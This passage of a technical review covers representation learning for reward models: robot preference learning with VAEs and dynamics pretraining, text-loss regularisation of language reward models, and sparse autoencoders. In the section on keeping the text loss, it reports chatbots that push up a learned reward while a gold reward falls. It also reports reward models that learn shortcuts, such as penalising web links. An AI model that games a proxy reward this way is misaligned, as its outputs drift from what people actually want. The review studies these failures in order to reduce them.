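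One proposed reason rewards might benefit more than policies is that the right action often depends on fine details, such as a few degrees of heading, while a reward may depend on something large and obvious, such as whether the agent is inside a coloured region. In seven expert CoinRun recordings, frames with similar expected returns lay close together in the VAE's embedding, but frames with the same action did not. This supports using reconstruction if the reward depends on coarse features.

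CoinRun is a poor test of this, however, because the coin is always to the right. An embedding that captures only how far the agent has travelled would also group frames by expected return, so the plot doesn't show that the VAE kept the feature that causes the reward.

In *Decoupling Representation Learning from Reinforcement Learning*, Stooke, Lee and colleagues (2021) found a clearer disadvantage for VAEs. They pretrained encoders on recordings of partly trained agents, froze them, and trained new policies on the encoders' outputs with the true reward. Their own loss, Augmented Temporal Contrast (ATC), matches each frame with one from slightly later in the same recording and shifts both images at random. In four simulated control tasks, ATC matched or beat the VAE and a contrastive loss without the time difference. It was the only one of the three to match or beat ordinary end-to-end training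 in every task.

For the VAE baseline in this comparison, Stooke and colleagues had the decoder produce a later frame instead of the current one because this gave better results. This suggests that part of the trouble with a VAE is its target, not simply its use of a decoder. But the next-frame decoder of Chen and colleagues, which also had a later target, did worse than their VAE in most pretraining tests. The two implementations differ in several ways, including whether the decoder sees the action, so they don't give a consistent answer about whether a later target helps.

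In Atari, ATC was the only pretrained encoder to match end-to-end training in Gravitar and Breakout, and it did best in Space Invaders. Results also depended on which recordings were used for pretraining. When ATC instead trained during play, without help from the reward loss, its Breakout scores fell below those of end-to-end training. All these policies received the true reward, so the experiments don't show which encoder would work best with a few hundred preference answers.

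### Long-run dynamics in offline preference learning

Pretraining on long-run dynamics has since produced large gains with preferences. The method in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, published in June 2026, learns the embeddings $F$ and $B$ from exploratory recordings that contain no rewards. It then fits a reward of the form

$$r(s) = \psi^{\top} B(s)$$

to 2,000 preference pairs from a simulated teacher. With $B$ frozen, this is a convex problem with typically a few hundred unknowns, so the fit has no bad local solutions. A second version also updates the embeddings and keeps the dynamics losses active while it does so.

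The table shows average returns over the four tasks in each domain. The baseline is the best of five existing methods that learn from fixed recordings. The frozen result for the cheetah is the mean of its four published task scores, because the average printed in the paper (344.7) doesn't match them.

| Domain | Best existing method | Pretrained, then frozen | Pretrained, then updated |
|---|---|---|---|
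| Cheetah | 313.4 | 423.7 | 621.7 |
| Walker | 253.8 | 533.4 | 762.9 |
| Quadruped | 631.1 | 663.4 | 846.9 |
| Point mass | 337.5 | 69.1 | 570.8 |

In the point-mass domain, where a small object has to move to a corner, the version with a frozen encoder did far worse than the best existing method. The researchers attribute weak results there to recordings that rarely cover parts of the space and to short clips that give little information about preferences. Dynamics pretraining, like reconstruction, can therefore leave a frozen encoder unsuited to the task. Updating the encoder recovered most of the lost performance, but the object still failed to reach one of the four corners, with an average return of 6.2.

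The gains persisted with far fewer labels. On the quadruped, reducing the preference pairs from 2,000 to 200 lowered performance by only about 10%. Results with real human labels were more modest. The method scored 71.2 on a button-pressing task, compared with 70.0 for an existing method. In two tasks with a robot hand and a pen, it scored higher than the existing method on one (89.0 versus 75.1) and lower on the other (70.2 versus 76.3).

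It is hard to tell how much of this is due to a better description of behaviour for the reward, because the same pretraining also produces a policy that can already pursue many different goals, while the rival methods have to learn a policy from low-quality recordings. A version that kept the pretraining but used an ordinary reward model scored 714.1 on the quadruped, above the best existing method but well below the full method. The main comparisons cover other preference methods and other reward-free methods based on dynamics or on the geometry of the state space, but they don't include a VAE.

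Losses based on time, like the temporal-distance loss in Bayesian REX, may also encourage rewards that rise as an episode goes on, regardless of progress. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 evaluators for this behaviour, most of them based on large pretrained models. The 1,117 test videos showed real robots and included cases where the robot achieved a condition and later lost it. Moment-by-moment scores followed the progression of the recording more closely than the actual state of the task. The study doesn't show which losses cause the problem, because it did not vary the pretraining loss, but it shows why a reward needs testing on recordings in which progress stalls or reverses.

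### Human knowledge in place of a generic loss

Some researchers doubt that any generic loss will find the features a particular person cares about. Tian, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback*, argue that proxy tasks such as predicting dynamics leave out the person's view of what matters and can make spurious correlations worse. The objection applies equally to reconstruction. Their method, RAPL, starts from an encoder pretrained on large image datasets. Like *What Matters to You?*, it uses all the human feedback to adjust the encoder, training on triplets drawn from preference rankings. The reward then measures how closely the robot's behaviour matches preferred behaviour in the adjusted embedding.

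On a real robot arm, Tian and colleagues used 20 human rankings to build this reward. They then used the reward to rank many more videos automatically and trained the robot's policy on those synthetic rankings. In three tasks, including picking up a bag of crisps without crushing it, they report needing five times less human preference data. The reduction matters because collecting 200 rankings for one task took about a day. RAPL's encoder was already pretrained on a great many images, so its success shows that a small number of human rankings can be effective when they are only used to adjust an existing encoder, not that unsupervised pretraining is useless.

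Koussios, Li and colleagues (August 2026), in *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning*, use no preference answers but put human knowledge into the loss. They start from a vision-language model, which embeds images and text in the same space. The reward is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the current image and a written description of the goal. Such rewards are noisy, so the researchers fine-tune the image encoder with one of two self-supervised losses.

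One of them uses changes to the image that should or should not affect the reward:

$$L = \beta\, \text{std}(\text{rewards of equivalent images}) - (1 - \beta)\, \text{std}(\text{rewards of different images})$$

The standard deviation measures how much the rewards in a group differ. For a cup that should stay upright, a left tilt and an equal right tilt would count as equivalent. The loss would then push the reward to depend on the size of the tilt and not on its direction. A VAE has to keep the direction to reconstruct its input.

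The other loss makes the reward change in proportion to the state. It divides each raw state coordinate by its average and then measures the distance between states, so, like reconstruction, it treats relevant and irrelevant coordinates alike. Koussios and colleagues acknowledge that it suits simple environments better than ones with many noisy coordinates, and they used it only in the two simplest environments.

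They measured the result with EPIC distance, which compares two reward functions while ignoring differences that don't affect the best behaviour. A lower distance is better. They also trained the same model on preference comparisons and counted how many comparisons it needed to match their method.

| Task | EPIC distance before | EPIC distance after | Comparisons saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 0.431 | 0.278 | 5,608 |
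| Driving a car up a hill | 0.311 | 0.233 | 670 |
| Reaching with a robot arm | 0.344 | 0.313 | 13,516 |
| Turning a cube in a robot hand | 0.296 | 0.261 | 8,755 |

The largest saving came in the reaching task, where the reward improved least. A large number in the last column may therefore be due as much to the preference baseline learning slowly as to the new losses working well. The experimenters also chose the loss and the equivalent images separately for each task, and specifying the right symmetries already gives the model part of what it is supposed to learn.

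The main experiments also had a favourable starting point, because Koussios and colleagues first trained the vision-language model on the true reward until it could partly solve each task. They did this to study refinement under controlled conditions. In further tests with weaker models, they found that the losses could not correct a reward that captured nothing useful about the scene. The experiments compare the refined model with the unrefined one, with another method of cleaning up its rewards and with preference training. They do not show whether reconstruction on the same images would have reduced the noise or added to it.

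## Auxiliary unsupervised losses in reward models for language

Reward models for chatbots almost always start from a network already trained on vast amounts of text, so researchers rarely ask whether to pretrain the encoder. They do ask whether an unsupervised loss still helps during preference training. It helped in most experiments from 2024 and 2025, especially on unfamiliar test data, but one retest found that the same loss made a smaller model worse.

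### From predicting text to scoring it

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and learns to predict each token from the ones before it:

$$L_{\text{next}} = -\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

At each token, a language model computes a hidden state, a vector of a few thousand numbers, and an output layer turns it into a probability for every possible next token. To make a reward model, one replaces the output layer with a layer that produces a single number, the score. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* (Riggs, 2024), a forum post about a reward model with 6.9 billion weights, gives typical sizes. The hidden state has about 4,000 entries and the vocabulary about 50,000 tokens, so a layer of about 4,000 weights replaces one of roughly 200 million. The new layer usually reads the hidden state at the last token of the response. The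 network then trains on preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss, and everything below the new layer acts as the encoder.

Like reconstruction, next-token prediction uses the data as its own target, so it doesn't need human answers. But the hidden state only has to contain what helps predict later text, not everything needed to rebuild the text so far. There is also no narrow embedding, because each token has its own hidden state and the network can use all the earlier ones. Next-token prediction has no KL term or added noise, so there is no variance threshold below which a feature disappears.

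Like a VAE's loss, the next-token loss may weight features of the data differently than a person would. Style affects the probability of nearly every token in a response, whereas a factual error may affect only one or two.

### Keeping the text loss during preference training

A new reward layer starts with random weights, and Kumar and colleagues had shown that training an encoder underneath such a layer can distort good features. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, tried to prevent this by keeping the old output layer alongside the new one. Both layers read the same hidden states, and training minimises

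$$L = (1 - \alpha)\, L_{\text{pref}} + \alpha\, L_{\text{text}}, \qquad L_{\text{text}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \pi(y_c \mid x)\big)$$

Here $\pi(y_c \mid x)$ is the probability that the old layer assigns to the response the person chose, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\alpha$ is 0.01 and $\beta$ is 0.1. For a response of 100 tokens, each with probability 0.37, $\log \pi$ is about −100 and $L_{\text{text}}$ is about 10, which is $\beta$ times the next-token loss on the response. After weighting by $\alpha$, it adds 0.1 to a preference loss that starts at about 0.69.

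The researchers trained reward models on pairs from Unified-Feedback, a large collection of preference data. They tested the models on unseen pairs from the same collection and on two unfamiliar datasets. The table shows preference accuracy on these tests for Gemma 2B, a model with about two billion weights.

| Training pairs | Method | Unified-Feedback (familiar) | HHH-Alignment (unfamiliar) | MT-Bench (unfamiliar) |
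|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | Frozen encoder | 62.2% | 68.8% | 67.6% |
| 8,000 | Preference loss only | 66.1% | 65.1% | 67.7% |
| 8,000 | With text loss | 69.0% | 71.9% | 69.8% |
| 40,000 | Frozen encoder | 63.9% | 68.6% | 68.2% |
| 40,000 | Preference loss only | 68.8% | 70.3% | 69.1% |
| 40,000 | With text loss | 71.5% | 78.7% | 73.0% |
| 400,000 | Frozen encoder | 63.8% | 66.4% | 69.5% |
| 400,000 | Preference loss only | 72.1% | 73.4% | 71.2% |
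| 400,000 | With text loss | 73.2% | 79.8% | 73.4% |

The text loss improved accuracy everywhere, by 1 to 3 points on familiar data and by 6 to 8 points on HHH-Alignment. With 8,000 pairs, ordinary preference training did worse than a frozen encoder on HHH-Alignment, which is the distortion that Yang and colleagues expected. The two were level on MT-Bench, so the evidence for distortion comes from one test set.

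The table slightly confounds two changes, because the model without the text loss has a linear reward layer and the model with it has a hidden layer of 1,024 units. Yang and colleagues also tested the text loss with a linear reward layer on RewardBench, a set of test pairs covering chat, safety and reasoning. With 40,000 training pairs, the text loss raised accuracy from 64.5% to 69.5% for Gemma 2B and from 68.2% to 78.3% for Mistral 7B, so it helps even without the hidden layer. But more than half of the Mistral gain came from the reasoning questions, where label smoothing, a standard way to discourage overconfident predictions, helped almost as much.

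This text loss trains only on the responses that people chose, so it is not fully unsupervised either. A variant trained on general web pages, books and papers is closer to the auxiliary losses in the robot experiments. With 400,000 preference pairs, it did about as well as the original on all three test sets. With 40,000 pairs, it reached 74.5% on HHH-Alignment, exactly halfway between the model without a text loss and the one trained on chosen responses. Text unrelated to the preferences therefore helps protect the encoder, but relevant text helps more when labels are scarce.

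The text loss also improved the policies trained on the learned rewards. The researchers trained reward models on 20,000 pairs labelled by a separate "gold" reward model, which stood in for human judgement, and then trained a chatbot on each learned reward. With ordinary reward models, the gold score soon began to fall while the learned score kept rising, whereas both rose when the reward model was trained with the text loss. GPT-4o compared the resulting chatbots on 100 prompts. For the smaller reward model, it preferred the chatbot trained with the text loss 68% of the time and the other chatbot 27% of the time. For the larger, the figures were 73% and 21%.

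### Retests in 2025

Two later studies used this method as a baseline for their own, which makes them fairly independent checks. In one of them, Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *GRAM*, trained on 400,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback with two Llama models:

| Base model | Test set | Preference loss only | With text loss | With part of the network frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | Unified-Feedback | 69.3% | 72.7% | 66.6% |
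| Llama 8B | RewardBench | 74.1% | 77.4% | 74.9% |
| Llama 8B | HHH-Alignment | 76.0% | 79.7% | 77.5% |
| Llama 3B | Unified-Feedback | 68.3% | 65.6% | 63.0% |
| Llama 3B | RewardBench | 72.8% | 71.2% | 70.5% |
| Llama 3B | HHH-Alignment | 76.1% | 72.4% | 67.5% |

The text loss raised accuracy by more than 3 points on every test set for the larger model and lowered it on every test set for the smaller one. Freezing part of the network hurt the smaller model even more. The smaller model's pretrained features may have needed to change more than either method allowed. But size can't be the whole explanation, since the text loss worked on Gemma 2B, which is even smaller.

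A poorly chosen weight is another possibility. Yang and colleagues found that the weight, $\alpha$, mattered more than any other setting. With the plain next-token loss and 40,000 pairs, raising $\alpha$ from 0.001 to 0.005 cut accuracy on HHH-Alignment from 80.7% to 72.4%, close to the 70.3% of a model without the text loss.

The other retest is more favourable to the text loss. *SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained reward models on only 1,000 labelled pairs and used them to filter a chatbot's training data. With two Gemma models as the base, reward models trained with the text loss led to better chatbots than ordinary reward models did on all four measures of safety and truthfulness, by 0.2 to 2.7 points.

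GRAM is closer to the pretraining in the robot experiments, because its unsupervised stage ends before preference training begins. The network first learns to write two responses to a prompt, without being told which is better. It then learns to name the preferred response when given a prompt and two responses. Wang and colleagues also use label smoothing in the second stage, so the fairest baseline is the same kind of model with label smoothing but no first stage. Over that baseline, the first stage raised RewardBench accuracy by similar amounts for both model sizes, from 80.7% to 85.1% for Llama 8B and from 79.0% to 83.6% for Llama 3B.

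The content of the unlabelled text also mattered. In a test on summaries with 5,000 labelled pairs, a reward model without pretraining on unlabelled text reached 56.5% accuracy. Pretraining on 100,000 pairs of responses unrelated to summaries raised this to 67.4%, compared with 71.6% for a general mixture and 74.7% for pairs of summaries.

### Sparse autoencoders inside reward models

Some language reward models do contain an autoencoder, but it reconstructs the network's hidden states instead of the text. (The variational methods for language models, variational preference learning and information bottlenecks, don't reconstruct either.) A sparse autoencoder (SAE) turns a hidden state $h$ into a much longer list of features $f_i$, nearly all of them zero, and rebuilds the hidden state as a weighted sum of fixed directions $d_i$:

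$$\hat{h} = \sum_i f_i d_i, \qquad L_{\text{SAE}} = \|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i|$$

The second term keeps most features at zero. Some versions drop it and keep only the $K$ largest features. An SAE limits how many entries can be active at once, whereas a VAE limits information with a short, noisy embedding. The SAE's limit is meant to make each feature correspond to one recognisable idea. *SAFER (2025)*, for example, uses an SAE to look for safety-related features in a finished reward model.

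In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) built a sparse autoencoder (SAE) into the reward model. They trained the SAE on hidden states from the middle layer of a Llama model, using 50 million passages of ordinary text. They then discarded the layers above, froze the SAE's encoder and put a linear reward layer on its features. They trained this reward layer and the lower half of the language model on about 80,000 preference pairs. In the version based on a three-billion-parameter model, 144 of about 49,000 features can be active at a time. Because the reward is a weighted sum of the features, one can read off how much each contributes. For instance, a feature that responds to advice on hacking and theft has a negative weight.

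The version based on an eight-billion-parameter model scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench. Replacing the SAE's encoder with a randomly initialised layer of the same size lowered the score to 68.4. Nearly half the difference came from one of the benchmark's six categories. The comparison suggests that reconstruction training produced more useful features than random weights, but Zhang and colleagues don't say whether the random layer stayed frozen as the SAE did.

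They also did not train the same half-network with an ordinary reward layer, which would have shown whether the SAE adds anything. The nearest substitute is Skywork-Llama-8B, a conventional reward model that scored 71.8, but that figure comes from a public leaderboard. An SAE computes its features from the hidden state, so they can't contain information the hidden state lacks. Any real advantage must come from arranging that information more conveniently or from the restriction acting as a regulariser.

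### What reconstruction error leaves out

Zhang and colleagues report no reconstruction error for their SAE. After it had learned to reconstruct its inputs, they trained the layers beneath it, which changed those inputs. But they varied the number of active features, which affects how accurately an SAE can reconstruct its input. In the smaller model, going from 48 active features to 240 raised the score only from 62.0 to 62.9. The choice of layer mattered far more, with scores of 36.2 at layer 7, 62.5 at layer 14 and 64.2 at layer 21.

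The SparseRM experiments measure more directly what an SAE loses. Liu and colleagues kept the language model frozen and used an existing SAE. They picked the 128 features that were active more often for preferred responses and the 128 active more often for rejected ones. A small neural reward layer then received one of four inputs, here with Gemma 9B:

| Input to the reward layer | SafeRLHF | Red-Teaming | TruthfulQA |
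|---|---|---|---|
| Full hidden state | 94.7% | 90.3% | 93.6% |
| Hidden state projected onto the selected SAE directions | 94.4% | 90.2% | 93.6% |
| Activations of the selected SAE features | 92.4% | 88.4% | 91.4% |
| Hidden state projected onto random directions | 93.0% | 88.0% | 90.7% |

The SAE's feature activations scored about 2 points lower than the full hidden state. Projecting the hidden state onto the same features' directions recovered nearly all of this difference, because a projection still has a value when the SAE sets the feature to zero. The sparse code therefore left out some information in the hidden state that people's preferences depended on. Random directions did about as well as the activations, as untrained baselines have in other cases.

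When Liu and colleagues used the reward models to filter a chatbot's training data, the selected directions produced chatbots that scored 0.3 to 1.2 points higher than those produced with the full hidden state. They argue that the selected directions are less sensitive to the difference between the training pairs and the chatbot's own responses. If so, a small loss of accuracy would be worth accepting, but the safety tests had only 1,000 pairs each, so differences of about a point could be due to chance.

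Riggs looked for the features behind a trained model's scores but could not fully explain the differences in score. The model gave lower scores to answers that contained web links and higher scores to answers with a pointless "Thank you. No problem!" added. Removing the responsible SAE features reduced these effects but often did not eliminate them. The remainder could be reconstruction error or features that Riggs had not found.

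The SAEs did worse in later layers, closer to the reward. At layer 20, the last one tested, the reconstructed hidden states had nearly the same direction as the originals but left much of the variance unexplained. This can happen when an SAE reproduces what all hidden states have in common but misses the differences between them, which the reward depends on. Riggs suggests training SAEs on reward differences as well as reconstruction, much as Bayesian REX added a ranking loss to its autoencoder.

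The reward model's penalty on links is a spurious feature that clearly comes from its training data. A commenter on the post counted 940 training pairs in which only the rejected response contained an https link and 199 in which only the preferred one did, so penalising links gives the right answer in 83% of these pairs. Pretraining on a lot of text evidently did not stop the reward model from learning this shortcut.

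### What bears on the robot experiments

The language results support one explanation for the robot findings, that preference training can damage an encoder and that a small auxiliary loss can limit the damage. A simple experiment in GridRobot, where the VAE's features were probably adequate, would be to keep the SIRL study's reconstruction loss on at a low weight while the encoder learns from human answers. This seems less promising in JacoRobot, where the VAE was a worse starting point than random weights.

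The best treatment of the encoder can also change with the number of labels. On HHH-Alignment, a frozen encoder did better than ordinary preference training with 8,000 pairs but worse with 40,000. The crossover point could be very different for a robot, whose reward may have to be learned from fewer than 200 answers.

These experiments cannot show whether reconstruction creates useful features, because every network had already been pretrained on a body of text far larger than any robot laboratory's collection of recordings. Even the randomly initialised layer in Zhang and colleagues' comparison sat on top of pretrained layers. The experiments also do not test a VAE's KL weight or a short embedding. A closer test would start with a small, randomly initialised language model and pretrain copies of it on the same modest collection of responses, using a VAE loss for one and next-token prediction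 for another. It would then train both, along with a copy that had no pretraining, on a few hundred preference pairs and compare the results.
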